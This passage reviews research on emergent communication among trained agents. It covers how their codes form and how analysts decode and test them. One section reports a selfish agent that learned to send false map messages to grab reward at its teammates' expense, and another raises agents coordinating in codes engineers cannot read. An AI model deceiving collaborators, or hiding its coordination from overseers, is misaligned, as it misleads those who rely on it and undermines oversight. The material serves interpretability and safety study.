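In code 1, the messages for any two objects differ in as many symbols as the objects differ in attributes, so the topographic similarity is 1. Code 2 only swaps the messages for the two circles, but the similarity falls to −0.5. In code 2, A means red in a message about a square and blue in a message about a circle, much like the symbols in Kottur and colleagues' second setting.

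The similarity score indicates how much work decoding is likely to be, but even a perfect score doesn't reveal what any symbol means. Exchanging A and B throughout code 1 swaps red and blue but leaves the similarity at 1.

In practice, scores have been far from perfect. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 363 everyday concepts, each described by a list of attributes such as having a tail or wheels. With messages of up to ten symbols, topographic similarity was 0.26, and 32 percent of the mammals had messages that began with the same two symbols. But agents with untrained networks also gave similar objects somewhat similar messages, because neural networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. A positive score is therefore weak evidence that the agents have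 learned a structured code.

Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, complained that researchers often claimed compositionality after inspecting messages by eye or labeling a few symbols by hand. In their own experiment, agents described pictures of scattered letters, and the receiver had to tell each picture apart from others with a slightly different arrangement. The agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time, and the similarity scores were positive, yet classifiers trained on the messages could not recover which letters the pictures contained. Keresztury and Bruni inferred that the messages described lower-level properties. The messages might instead have encoded the letters in a form that the classifiers couldn't extract, but either way a person would have struggled to read the messages.

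### Agents send only what the task requires

Suppose the runner has a crude heat sensor that can only tell north or east from south or west. The scout then needs just two symbols, A for north or south and B for east or west. The runner combines the symbol with its own reading and always finds the target. An analyst who tabulates symbols against sectors will find that A goes with two opposite sectors, and may think the code is defective or the scout can't see properly.

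Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, found that trained agents tend toward such economical codes. In one of their games, the sender sees an 8-bit number. The receiver sees the last k bits and has to output all eight. The sender has 1,024 symbols, more than enough to transmit the whole number. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how varied the messages m are, and in a successful team it has to satisfy

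8 ≥ H(m) ≥ 8 − k.

The upper limit holds because the sender computes its message from an 8-bit input, so the messages can't be more varied than the inputs. The lower limit holds because the receiver has to get the 8 − k missing bits from the message.

As long as the receiver lacked at least one bit, the entropy of the messages stayed close to the lower limit. This held for three training methods, even though two of them included a term that rewards varied messages. In a second game, the agents had to sort pictures of two-digit numbers into between 2 and 100 classes. Here too the messages carried little more information than was needed to name the class, so they in effect left out what the picture looked like. The pressure toward low entropy was stronger when training made the channel behave more like a discrete one.

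Entropy fell during training when it started above the minimum and rose when it started below, so the agents didn't end up near the minimum just because they failed to discover richer codes.

The exception was the case in which the receiver already saw all eight bits. The messages should have been empty, but they carried considerable information about the number. Shuffling them among the inputs hardly affected the receiver's accuracy, so the receiver was ignoring them, which left the sender under no pressure to be economical. This fits Lowe and colleagues' finding that messages can be informative by accident, and it means that the messages with the most content in a swarm's log could be the ones that affect receivers least.

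Kharitonov and colleagues analyzed only teams with nearly perfect scores, and recent work has weakened their conclusion somewhat. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) searched over training settings to generate a wide variety of codes. It found a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and task success, but nothing it would call strict minimization, and it recommends more investigation before anyone accepts or rejects the earlier claim. Analysts can expect messages to carry little information, but not necessarily the bare minimum.

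### Which facts get into the message

When several facts would help the receiver equally well, the sender's choice of which to send can be as arbitrary as its choice of symbols. In *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019) gave a sender objects with five features, each of which could take four values. The receiver had to distinguish the sender's object from one alternative. The sender had 1,100 symbols available, enough to give each of the 1,024 possible objects its own, but it used only about 50 on average, and the pair succeeded 98.6 percent of the time.

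Describing only three of the five features, which takes 4³ = 64 symbols, is enough for a success rate of about 99 percent. A random alternative matches the target on all three only one time in 64, and the receiver then guesses right half the time. In each run, the messages did carry more information about three of the features than about the other two, but which three varied from run to run.

The experimenters then made one feature uninformative by giving it the same value in 75 percent of objects. The agents ignored it almost completely, and their messages conveyed more about the other four. Knowing how often each value occurs can therefore help an analyst guess which features a sender has left out, but not which of the equally useful features it has kept.

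Lazaridou and colleagues showed how much the content of the agents' messages depends on the details of the task. In their second study, agents saw images of single objects in eight colors and five shapes, placed at various positions on a floor. The networks learned to process the images from scratch, with success in the game as the only training signal.

| Game | Images to choose from | Same viewpoint | Distinct messages | Success | What the messages described |
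|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Yes | 1,068 | 93.7% | Position |
| B | 2 | Yes | 13 | 93.2% | Hard to interpret |
| C | 2 | No | 8 | 86.0% | Mainly color |
| D | 2 | No | 5 | 90.4% | Color |

In game A, the beginning of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. People playing similar games often use position too. In game B, which had only one alternative to the target, the agents did just as well with 13 messages that had no obvious relation to the object's attributes. In game C, the sender and receiver saw the target at different locations, so describing its position no longer helped, and the agents switched to a code of eight messages, mainly about color. Game D differed from C in having equal numbers of colors and shapes, and the agents used five messages that sorted the objects perfectly by color.

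Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the codes overfit to the particular game, since both their form and their content changed while success hardly did. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) confirms that the choice of game is still a central concern, and describes how the number of alternatives changes the receiver's task. With few alternatives, the receiver only has to tell them apart, but when they include every possible object, it has to reconstruct the target in full.

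In game C, the sender's messages mostly omitted the object's position, even though a simple classifier could recover it from the sender's internal activations 85.9 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Examining the sender's network would therefore not have settled what its messages were about.

### Agents that could talk about noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) gives the clearest demonstration that a successful code may have nothing to do with human concepts. Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the referential game in which both agents see the same two photographs. The photographs showed 463 concepts, such as beavers and bayonets, and each pair showed two different concepts. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers from a network trained to recognize objects, so the inputs already grouped similar things together and gave the sender enough information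 to signal a concept such as "beaver".

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained the agents from 100 random starting points (seeds). They then measured how similar every pair of photographs was in the input and in each agent's internal representations, and correlated these similarities between sender, receiver and input. In the 96 successful runs, the correlation was 0.98 between sender and receiver but only 0.33 between either agent and the input. In the 4 failed runs, the agents correlated less with each other (0.39) and more with the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). Learning to communicate had made the two agents' similarities more alike and less like those that people would recognize.

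Two pictures of avocados, for example, had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender's network. The similarity between pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Two pictures of dogs became less alike in the sender's network, even though the game never required the agents to distinguish between pictures of the same concept. If the agents had simply stopped making that distinction, the two pictures would have become more alike.

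A second version of the game was meant to force the agents to use concepts. The sender and receiver saw different pictures of a beaver, so they no longer had the details of a single photograph in common. Only 19 of the 100 runs succeeded. In those runs, the correlation was 0.90 between the agents and about 0.4 with the input, so the anomaly was nearly as strong as in the first version.

The experimenters then replaced the photographs with random numbers. The table gives the success rate of each version's best run. Guessing would score 50 percent.

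| Trained with | Tested with same pictures | Tested with different pictures | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Random numbers don't depict objects, so the agents must have been using some property that noise also has. The agents trained with different pictures even did better on noise than on the game they were trained on.

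In a last test, Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and swapped which of the two was the target. The sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99 percent of pairs. They took this as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs, as in "the brighter one", rather than describing the target alone. But a sender that described only the target would also change its symbol most of the time, since the target is different. With 100 symbols, it would give two unrelated noise inputs the same symbol at least 1 percent of the time, and more often if it used some symbols more than others. The observed rate is therefore just above the highest rate such a sender could reach. Keeping the target and changing only the alternative would have been a more direct test.

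If the symbols do express comparisons, a table matching symbols to objects will fail to show what they mean, because agents would use the symbol for "brighter" to describe a beaver next to a dark object, and also to describe that dark object next to a darker one.

Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that agents settle on these codes because they are under pressure to send little information. Naming one of about 500 categories takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, whereas comparing the average brightness of two pictures takes only a few, so agents under this pressure will compare brightness instead.

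### Taking the shortcut away

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, responded by using data augmentation, a standard technique in image recognition, to make such shortcuts unreliable. During training, the sender and receiver each saw their own randomly cropped, recolored and blurred copy of the target. The two copies would often differ in brightness or in the value of a particular pixel, but a dog would usually still be recognizable in both. The game was also harder than earlier ones. The sender saw only the target and had 2,048 symbols to choose from, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 images.

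Without augmentation, agents with separate vision networks found the right photograph 91.2 percent of the time. They also identified 43.4 percent of pure noise images, where chance is 0.8 percent, and agents that shared a vision network identified 84.7 percent. With augmentation, success on noise fell to chance in both cases. Success on photographs also fell, to about 82 percent, so the shortcut had added roughly ten percentage points.

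A team that fails on noise may still use symbols that mean nothing to people, as Dessì and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore compared the symbols with the human labels of the photographs, using normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1. The best augmented team scored 0.58. The team that had done best on noise showed no significant association between its symbols and the labels.

Some of the augmented team's most common symbols corresponded to recognizable themes that have no single English word, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors or objects that glow in the dark. Others were harder to characterize, and several overlapped. When the agents used the same symbols for categories they had not encountered in training, they succeeded 72.0 percent of the time. The researchers call the code only partially interpretable, and they did not test whether a person working alongside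 such agents could rely on the symbols.

### Shuffling the symbols

Augmentation affects what the messages are about, but the symbols remain arbitrary. Any of the 2,048 symbols could still mean "birds on branches", and agents in a new training run would presumably settle on a different one. Cope and Schoots tried to reduce this arbitrariness by making it useless for the agents to memorize a fixed code.

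In one game, a teacher and a student both see three different items, one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the items and sends a symbol, and the student has to name the item. Agents trained with copies of themselves ignored the opening demonstration because they had already settled on a code during training. They played perfectly with their own copies, but with a partner from another training run they succeeded 39 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

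Channel permutation randomly reassigns the symbols at the start of each training episode. For example, if the student receives D when the teacher sends A, it will receive D for every A until the episode ends. The student therefore can't succeed by memorizing a code and has to learn it from the demonstration. Agents trained this way succeeded 96 percent of the time with partners they had not trained with. Only the student had to adapt, since the teacher could keep using the same code and let the channel scramble it.

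A related method, message mutation, occasionally replaces a symbol during the demonstration, so that the teacher has to adapt to the altered code too. With a mutation probability of 0.3, success with strangers was 98 percent. When the channel replaced every symbol, success fell to 49 percent because the teachers never learned to construct a usable code of their own. Each setting had three to six agents, and the game had three items.

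With this kind of training, an outside observer who sees the items during the demonstration can learn the code along with the student, without access to either network. But a table compiled from one mission may be useless for the next, and an observer who misses the demonstration has no basis for decoding the messages. The method also requires a time when both agents see the same things. A scout and runner could calibrate their symbols over known targets before takeoff, but a swarm already in flight may not get the chance.

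### From picking pictures to acting in a world

Most of this evidence comes from games in which the receiver's only action is to choose an answer. The symmetry argument also applies to a drone swarm, because it doesn't depend on the task. As long as the channel treats symbols alike, retraining a swarm can permute the symbols' meanings without changing performance. An operator who receives retrained networks in a software update has to check the old decoding table before reusing it.

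The findings on content carry over less directly to agents that act in a world. A receiver that only has to choose between two photographs can use any difference between them, including one that people can't see. But a runner has to fly somewhere, and a message such as "the brighter one" won't get it there unless it can see the candidates itself. Useful messages between such agents are therefore tied more closely to things that an engineer can name, such as positions, obstacles and headings.

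The messages may still refer to things the engineer has not thought of. A scout that can see the runner might send "turn left" where the analyst expects "north". Since the correct turn depends on where the runner is, the same symbol would appear with every sector, and a table of symbols against sectors would look random. A symbol's meaning can also depend on when it is sent. In the prisoners' riddle of Foerster and colleagues, the meaning of the light switch depended on the day.

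The pattern Kharitonov and colleagues observed, in which agents send only what the task requires, also depends on the receiver needing the message. In a swarm, that need can change within seconds. A runner far from the target may depend completely on the scout until its own camera makes the scout's messages unnecessary. The pattern would then hold for some parts of a mission and not for others.

Few researchers have tested these expectations on agents that do more than refer to objects. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) calls the interpretability of learned codes a notable gap in the literature. It tests its algorithm for extracting rules from messages on the two-agent signaling game that Lewis described in 1969.

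## How are messages decoded after training, and how much is recovered?

An analyst who knows what the sender observed can decode an arbitrary code as easily as a sensible one. Decoding gets difficult when messages are long or consist of real numbers, or when the sender describes things the analyst hasn't thought of.

### Counting and clustering

The simplest method is to tabulate logged messages against the situations in which the sender sent them, as with the drones' four symbols. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) points out that the early papers on trained channels mostly grouped situations by message this way, then tried to label the groups by hand.

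Continuous messages rarely repeat exactly, so the analyst has to sort them into clusters first. A common algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of center points among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest center. It then moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster is then treated as one symbol in the table. If the analyst chooses too few clusters, the messages for north and east may end up in the same one, and with too many, the messages for north may be split into several clusters that look like separate symbols.

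Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried tabulation on a referential game with photographs. Each message consisted of six symbols from an alphabet of 64 and an end marker. The researchers kept only photographs that showed a single kind of object, and labeled each message with whichever of 12 categories it most often accompanied. The labels had an F1 score of 0.643, where 1 means that every label is right and no category goes undetected.

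For 67 percent of the messages, one category made up more than half of the photographs, so the table gave no majority reading for about a third of them. One category made up more than nine tenths of the photographs for only 23 percent of the messages. Rare messages can inflate such figures, since a message that occurs once has only one category. An analyst can guard against this by compiling the table from one set of episodes and scoring it on another.

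A mixed row in the table has several possible explanations. The sender may be describing something else, such as the background, or its message may depend on context, like the symbol for "turn left". Levy and colleagues also mention agents that use one message for images with no observable similarity and still succeed at the game.

### Probes and their baselines

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen fact from a message. The analyst labels every logged message with that fact, such as the target's sector, then trains the probe on part of the log and measures its accuracy on the rest. Unlike a table, a probe can make predictions for messages it has never encountered, because it learns which features of a message go with which answer. But it predicts only the fact it was trained on, so a probe for sectors can't detect that a message reports the wind.

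The accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, which is what a probe could score without the message. If the four sectors are equally likely, the baseline is 25 percent. If the target is in the north in 70 percent of episodes, a probe that always answers "north" scores 70 percent, so a result of 75 percent would be only 5 points better. One good way to find the baseline is to shuffle the messages among the episodes and train the same probe again. Shuffling preserves how often each message and each situation occurs but breaks the link between them.

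A high score also doesn't establish that the receiver uses the information. Suppose the scout sends two numbers, and the runner responds only to whether each is positive or negative, which is enough to tell four sectors apart. The scout's battery level also shifts the first number slightly, from 2.31 when full to 2.27 when half empty. A large probe with enough data can learn to read the battery level from these small differences, although the runner flies the same way in either case. A simpler probe is less likely to detect them, but it may also miss information that the receiver's network can extract. To find out what the runner does with a message, the analyst has to change it and see how the runner responds.

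In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) used a probe to argue that a learned code was opaque to people. Two agents started in fixed corners of a 5-by-5 grid and had to be on the treasure's cell at the same time. Each saw its own position and the treasure but not the other agent, and sent one of four symbols at every step. Some pairs learned their own code. Other pairs used a fixed rule that chose the symbol based on which of four quadrants the treasure was in, relative to the sender.

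Over the last 100 of 500 training episodes, the pairs with a learned code needed 28.7 steps on average, compared with 43.2 for the pairs with the fixed rule. A probe predicted the sender's situation from the learned symbols with 58 percent accuracy (±5 points; chance was 25 percent), and with 100 percent accuracy for the fixed rule. Zhang concludes that the learned code carried relevant information in a form that doesn't match human categories, and that agents lose efficiency when they must use a code people can read.

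This is a lot to conclude from ten runs of a very small game, and the figures raise doubts. No cell is more than eight moves from a corner, and an agent that reaches the treasure can wait there. Two agents that ignored each other could therefore finish in about eight steps, plus a few for the random moves that training required. Both groups were far slower, so the gap between them may reflect incomplete training more than their codes. The paper also gives the entropy of the learned symbols as 2.6 bits, but the maximum for four symbols is 2 bits.

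The 58 percent doesn't establish that the code was opaque either. The partner can already see the treasure but doesn't know the sender's position. A symbol that meant "I have arrived" would be easy for a person to understand, but a probe for quadrants would do badly on it. Two of the four symbols also made up 77 percent of the traffic partway through training. If that persisted, and the four situations were equally common, no probe that reads one symbol at a time could have scored above 73 percent. Such a probe can give only one answer per symbol, and each answer is right in at most 25 percent of all cases, so the two common symbols contribute at most 50 percentage points. The two rare ones contribute at most 23, because they make up only 23 percent of the traffic.

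### Finding the parts of a message

A table treats each message as a whole, which wastes effort if the code has parts. The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* looks for these parts. Its input is a log of messages together with a list of properties for each thing the sender saw. Suppose a scout reports a target's direction and whether it is moving, using four symbols:

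| Target | Message |
|---|---|
| North, moving | K A P X |
| North, parked | K A Q X |
| South, moving | K B P Y |
| South, parked | K B Q Y |

First, the algorithm groups the messages by one property. For direction, KAPX and KAQX form the northern group, and KBPY and KBQY the southern one. Second, it looks for positions that stay the same within a group. These are the first, second and fourth, which hold K, A and X in the northern group and K, B and Y in the southern one. Third, it combines positions that change together. The second and fourth always switch from A and X to B and Y, so it treats them as a single marker. Fourth, it discards positions that are the same in every group, which removes the K. The resulting rule is that A in second place with X in fourth means north, and B with Y means south. Running the same steps on movement shows that P in third place means moving and Q means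 parked.

A single unusual message can change the result of the second step. If the scout sent KBPX just once for a target in the north, the second position would no longer be constant in the northern group, and half of the marker would disappear. For one of the two datasets, the experimenters therefore generated 100 images for every combination of properties and dropped any message that made up less than 15 percent of the messages for that combination.

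That dataset contained drawings of two shapes in various relative positions. Receivers picked the right drawing only 24 to 36 percent of the time, depending on how the networks processed the images. The algorithm found 6, 8 or 10 rules per sender. In one version, seven of the ten symbols in each message never changed. One combination of the other three meant that both shapes were filled in but different from each other. None of the rules covered the shapes' relative positions, so the senders had apparently left these out of their messages.

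The second dataset consisted of photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas and wheels. Receivers succeeded 94 to 95 percent of the time, and the algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. But the messages had hardly any compositional structure. For one sender, each rule matched a combination of symbols to a single value of one property, such as skateboarding, so the rules resembled a table of whole messages.

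The algorithm therefore found meaningful parts in a code that mostly failed, but few in one that worked. The paper measures success by the rules themselves and doesn't report how often they would correctly decode a new message. The rule about filled shapes exists only because the experimenters had put "both filled" on the list of properties beforehand. They consider drawing up such a list for more complex images or other tasks an open problem.

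### Matching beliefs

Andreas and colleagues wanted to translate agents' messages into phrases that people use. They collected phrases from people who had played the same games as the agents or described the same kinds of images. A translation may be uninformative if it is simply the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends a given message. Suppose that, wherever the target is, human scouts say "go" 60 percent of the time, name the correct sector 36 percent of the time, and mistakenly name each of the two neighboring sectors 2 percent of the time. The most common phrase in situations where the trained scout sends C is then "go", which doesn't indicate where to fly.

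The method instead compares what a listener would believe after each message. Write x_a for the speaker's observation, x_b for the listener's, and z for the message. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief about the speaker's observation is

p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′) · p(x′, x_b),

where the sum runs over every observation x′ the speaker might have had. The mismatch between a message z and a phrase z′ is then

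q(z, z′) = E[ Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) · log ( p(x_a | z, x_b) / p(x_a | z′, x_b) ) ].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two beliefs are identical. E is the average over situations, weighted toward those where speakers would be likely to use both z and z′. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest q.

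For the drones, C leaves the listener certain that the target is in the north. After "go", all four sectors remain equally likely, so the mismatch is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After "north", the listener gives north a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.9, so the mismatch is log₂ (1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The method therefore translates C as "north", even though people say "go" more often.

One could also match messages by what they make the listener do, but that can produce false translations. In an example from the paper, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked large or small to match the shape's size. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever but gives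 it a false idea of the shape. Andreas and colleagues preferred "many" because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what the agents communicate.

They also proved that this choice limits how much reward the listener can lose. In a game with one message, one action and rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who always takes the best action given its beliefs loses at most √(2D) on average if the mismatch is at most D, measured with natural logarithms. This bound is loose. For "north", D is 0.105 and the bound is 0.46, yet a runner who hears "north" would fly north every time and lose nothing. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound rules nothing out, because the listener can never lose more than 1.

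In the experiments, the agents' messages were vectors of 64 numbers. In two referential games, one with colors and one with photographs of birds, belief matching did better than choosing a phrase at random or choosing the most common phrase. In the color game, a simulated human listener did slightly better with translations of the agents' messages than with messages from human speakers.

The hardest test was a game in which two cars that can't see each other must reach their goals without colliding. Paid players supplied close to 400 games with more than 2,000 messages. To test a translation, the experimenters gave a listener the translated message and two possible situations, one of which was the speaker's. They used a statistical model in place of human listeners, and it agreed with real people's judgments 77 percent of the time in this game.

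| Speaker → listener | Random phrase | Most common phrase | Belief matching | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent → model of a human | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% (human speaker) |
| Human → agent | 50% | 45% | 61% | 85% (agent speaker) |

*Correct guesses of the speaker's situation in the driving game. Guessing at random scores 50 percent.*

The first row is the relevant one for someone who wants to read the agents' messages. The listener scored 7 points above chance with translated messages and 27 points above chance with human messages. In a test of driving itself, the experimenters replayed a person's moves and translated that person's messages for the agent. Pairs completed the drive in 67 percent of games with belief matching, 64 percent with random phrases, and 71 percent when two agents used their own code. These results are nine years old and the agents were small, but the method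 is unusual in testing whether a translation would help a listener form correct beliefs.

### Translating without paired examples

Belief matching requires knowing how likely the sender is to send each message in each situation. Levy and colleagues attempted the more ambitious task of translating whole messages into English sentences, without giving the translation system data on which message went with which picture. The method comes from research on human languages that have few translated texts.

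The method uses two separate collections of text: messages that agents exchanged about photographs in a referential game, and captions that people wrote for photographs from the same dataset. A network first learns English from a large body of text, then continues training on the agents' messages. In the last stage, it is trained on two tasks. In denoising, it restores sentences and messages that have been deliberately corrupted. In back-translation, it translates a caption into the agents' code and back into English, and training corrects it where the result differs from the original caption. It does the same starting from messages.

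A round trip alone can't guarantee a correct translation. If the network swapped the messages for giraffes and buses in both directions, every caption would still come back unchanged. Differences in how often giraffes and buses occur, and in what they occur with, can expose the error. The method therefore needs uneven data. With the scout's four symbols and four equally likely sectors, all 24 possible dictionaries would fit equally well.

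Levy and colleagues trained agents on four versions of the game, which differed in how the nine wrong pictures related to the target. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each photograph had five reference captions, and the best match counted.

| Wrong pictures | Agents' success | BLEU of translations |
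|---|---|---|
| One from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| Same category as the target | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| Same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 |

Untrained agents scored 0.07. A second measure used CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture. It gave 0.19 for the best version, 0.15 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for the human captions. By this measure, the best version's translations closed a little under a third of the gap between the untrained agents' meaningless messages and the human captions.

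The examples in the paper come from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, and even these contain invented details. One translation describes a man in a black shirt with a cell phone as "A person in a blue shirt is holding a cell phone". Another adds a computer mouse that wasn't in the picture. Levy and colleagues suspect that the system pads its sentences to the usual length of a caption.

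The untrained agents are also an easy baseline to beat, because captions in this dataset resemble one another. A fluent sentence about a man on a tennis court will share some words with the captions of many photographs, whatever the message was. A stricter baseline would score each translation against the captions of a different photograph. For calibration, the researchers also used the same system to translate Chinese captions, with a smaller collection of text, and it scored only 5.65. It translated a sentence about two zebras strolling on the grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field", an error that an operator reading only the translation would have no reason to suspect.

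The translator rarely had to interpret a message that wasn't in its training data, an advantage it might not have elsewhere. Only 0.8 to 6.9 percent of the test messages were new across the four versions. Its results on the same photographs also didn't correlate between codes from different training runs, which Levy and colleagues attribute to each team having a distinct code. Each new code requires a new translator, which took about 48 hours to train on their hardware.

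In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) discuss this kind of translation as one response to the risk that agents in electricity grids might coordinate in codes no engineer can follow. They acknowledge the invented details and the variation between runs. On this evidence, translation may suggest what agents are communicating about, but it isn't reliable enough for diagnosing a fault.

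### When a message decodes correctly and is false

A correctly decoded message may still be false. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) demonstrated this with simulated robots on a grid. In one task, six agents had to visit every free cell of a 24-by-24 map, and each earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had covered yet. They sent encoded versions of their local maps to others within range.

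After training a cooperative team, the experimenters replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximize only its own reward, while the others' networks stayed fixed. They repeated the experiment on a map split in half, where only cells in the right half counted, and in a task where 16 agents had to reach assigned goals without blocking one another.

| Task | Cooperative agents, original team | Cooperative agents, with the selfish agent | Selfish agent | Selfish agent, unable to send |
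|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the map | 67.1 | 45.6 | 103.7 | 45.5 |
| Covering half the map | 52.9 | 34.8 | 90.9 | 27.6 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 8.9 | 37.7 | 17.8 |

*Average reward per agent.*

The selfish agent more than doubled its reward by communicating, at the others' expense. To find out how, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter on 50,000 samples from the cooperative agents. This network reconstructs the sender's observation from its message as a map, which a person can compare with the sender's true map. For cooperative agents, the two maps largely agreed. For the selfish agent, the interpreter produced a map of covered cells that didn't match the cells the agent had actually covered, and in the third task it produced a false goal.

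A bad reconstruction could also mean that the selfish agent had switched to a different code, which the interpreter couldn't read. But the other agents' networks hadn't changed, so they still responded to messages according to the old code. In support of this explanation, a second interpreter, trained on what the agents computed after combining the messages they received, showed that the selfish agent's messages had distorted the others' picture of which cells the team had covered.

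The selfish agent learned to send false messages without being trained to deceive. Its training left out the other agents' rewards, and false messages increased its own reward where the agents competed for the same cells or passages. When the experimenters put it in a separate half of the map, where it had nothing to gain from the others, its messages made no difference to performance. When they let the cooperative agents continue training alongside it, those agents recovered most of their losses, and the selfish agent ended up with less reward than they did.

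The experimenters could identify the false messages because the simulator gave them the sender's true map. An operator in the field who had only the interpreter's output would see the same false map that misled the other agents.

### What the analyst has to supply

All these methods require someone to choose the possible answers first: the categories in a table, the label a probe predicts, the properties that ASRD receives, the phrases of human players or the captions of photographs. The interpreter's answers are less restricted, but they still take the form of a map. If the scout's symbol indicates a crosswind and wind isn't among the options, the analyst may not notice. A table will at least have a mixed row, and belief matching will show a large mismatch even for its best phrase, but a translation system will produce a fluent sentence about something else.

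The methods also require the sender's observations. Unsupervised translation can learn without them, but Levy and colleagues still needed each photograph's captions to evaluate the translations. Recorded radio traffic alone would not be enough to decode even the scout's four equally frequent symbols.

Finally, a decoding holds only for situations like those in the log. If fog never occurred in the simulator, nobody knows what the scout sends in fog. It may send C because its network responds to a gray image much as it does to a target in the north. Discarding rare messages, as the ASRD experimenters did, makes rules easier to find but could remove the messages that go with unusual events. Darius and colleagues point out that when agents keep learning in operation, their codes drift, which makes it hard to define normal traffic. A table compiled before launch could then go out of date during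 the mission.

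## What does altering a message reveal about its meaning?

A decoding table summarizes what the sender does. If the scout sends C only when the target is in the north, an analyst will expect the runner to fly north whenever it receives C. The analyst can't confirm this from the log, which has no cases of C being sent with the target elsewhere, but can test it by supplying C when the target is in the east and watching where the runner goes.

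One-step CIC is not enough to test what a message means, because it is 2 bits both for a runner that flies to the sector in the table and for one that always flies to the opposite sector. A test of meaning has to compare the runner's action with a prediction.

### A test in five steps

1. Pause the simulator just before the runner receives a symbol, and save everything: the positions of the drones and the target, the runner's memory, and the state of the random-number generator.
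2. Write down what the decoding table predicts for each replacement symbol.
3. Resume the simulation with a replacement in place of the scout's symbol and everything else as saved.
4. Record what the runner does over several steps.
5. Return to the saved state and repeat the run with control symbols.

One control is to give the runner the scout's original symbol again. If the runner then acts differently than it did the first time, something besides the message has changed. Zhang and Emu ruled this out in their tests on language models, where repeated runs with identical settings reproduced the output exactly.

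Another control is to try the other wrong symbols. Suppose the target is in the east and the scout sends A, but the analyst replaces it with C and the runner turns north, which fits the table. If the runner also turns north on B and D, it may go north whenever a symbol conflicts with its other information. The result supports the table only if B sends the runner west and D sends it south.

Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one that the receiver had produced itself from the same question. With the smaller model on the mathematics questions, the receiver did better with the sender's message than with one about a different question. It did 2 percentage points worse than with its own message, but that difference could be due to chance. The content was useful, but there was no evidence that it had to come from a second agent.

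The analyst records several steps because the first action can mislead. If a runner with a short-range heat sensor receives a false C, it might fly north, find nothing, and circle until it reaches the target in the east. Its first move suggests that it goes wherever C directs it, but the whole path shows that C only determines where the search begins. A forged symbol would then delay the team without making the mission fail.

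The table can also be right about the scout and wrong about the runner. Suppose that in training the scout sent its symbol only at launch, when the runner always faced north. The runner could have learned to treat C as "straight ahead", A as "turn right", D as "turn around" and B as "turn left". At launch, these instructions lead to the same sectors as the table, so every substitution there would confirm the table. If a symbol arrives late, after the runner has turned east, the results are different:

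| Symbol supplied | Table predicts | Runner facing north | Runner facing east |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | North | North | East |
| A | East | East | South |
| D | South | South | West |
| B | West | West | North |

The scout still sends C only for targets in the north, so more data on the scout would not expose the error. The analyst has to vary the runner's situation as well as the symbol.

### Changing the goal, then the message

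Lowe and colleagues recommend changing something in the environment and observing the message, then changing the message and observing the behavior. Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, did this with agents that had to find a goal on a 5-by-5 grid, using five layouts of walls. At the start of each episode, the sender saw the goal and sent one symbol, which stayed visible to the receiver. The receiver started in the center and saw only its own position and the symbol. Both agents earned a reward if the receiver reached the goal, and episodes could end at random, which favored short paths.

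To find out what the sender's symbols meant, the experimenters placed the goal in each free cell and recorded which symbol the sender used. With three symbols, each generally covered a connected region. In a layout called *Pong*, one symbol covered everything left of the center, and in a layout with two rooms, one covered everything right of it. With nine symbols, most symbols each indicated goals along one shortest path from the center, while some indicated a single cell.

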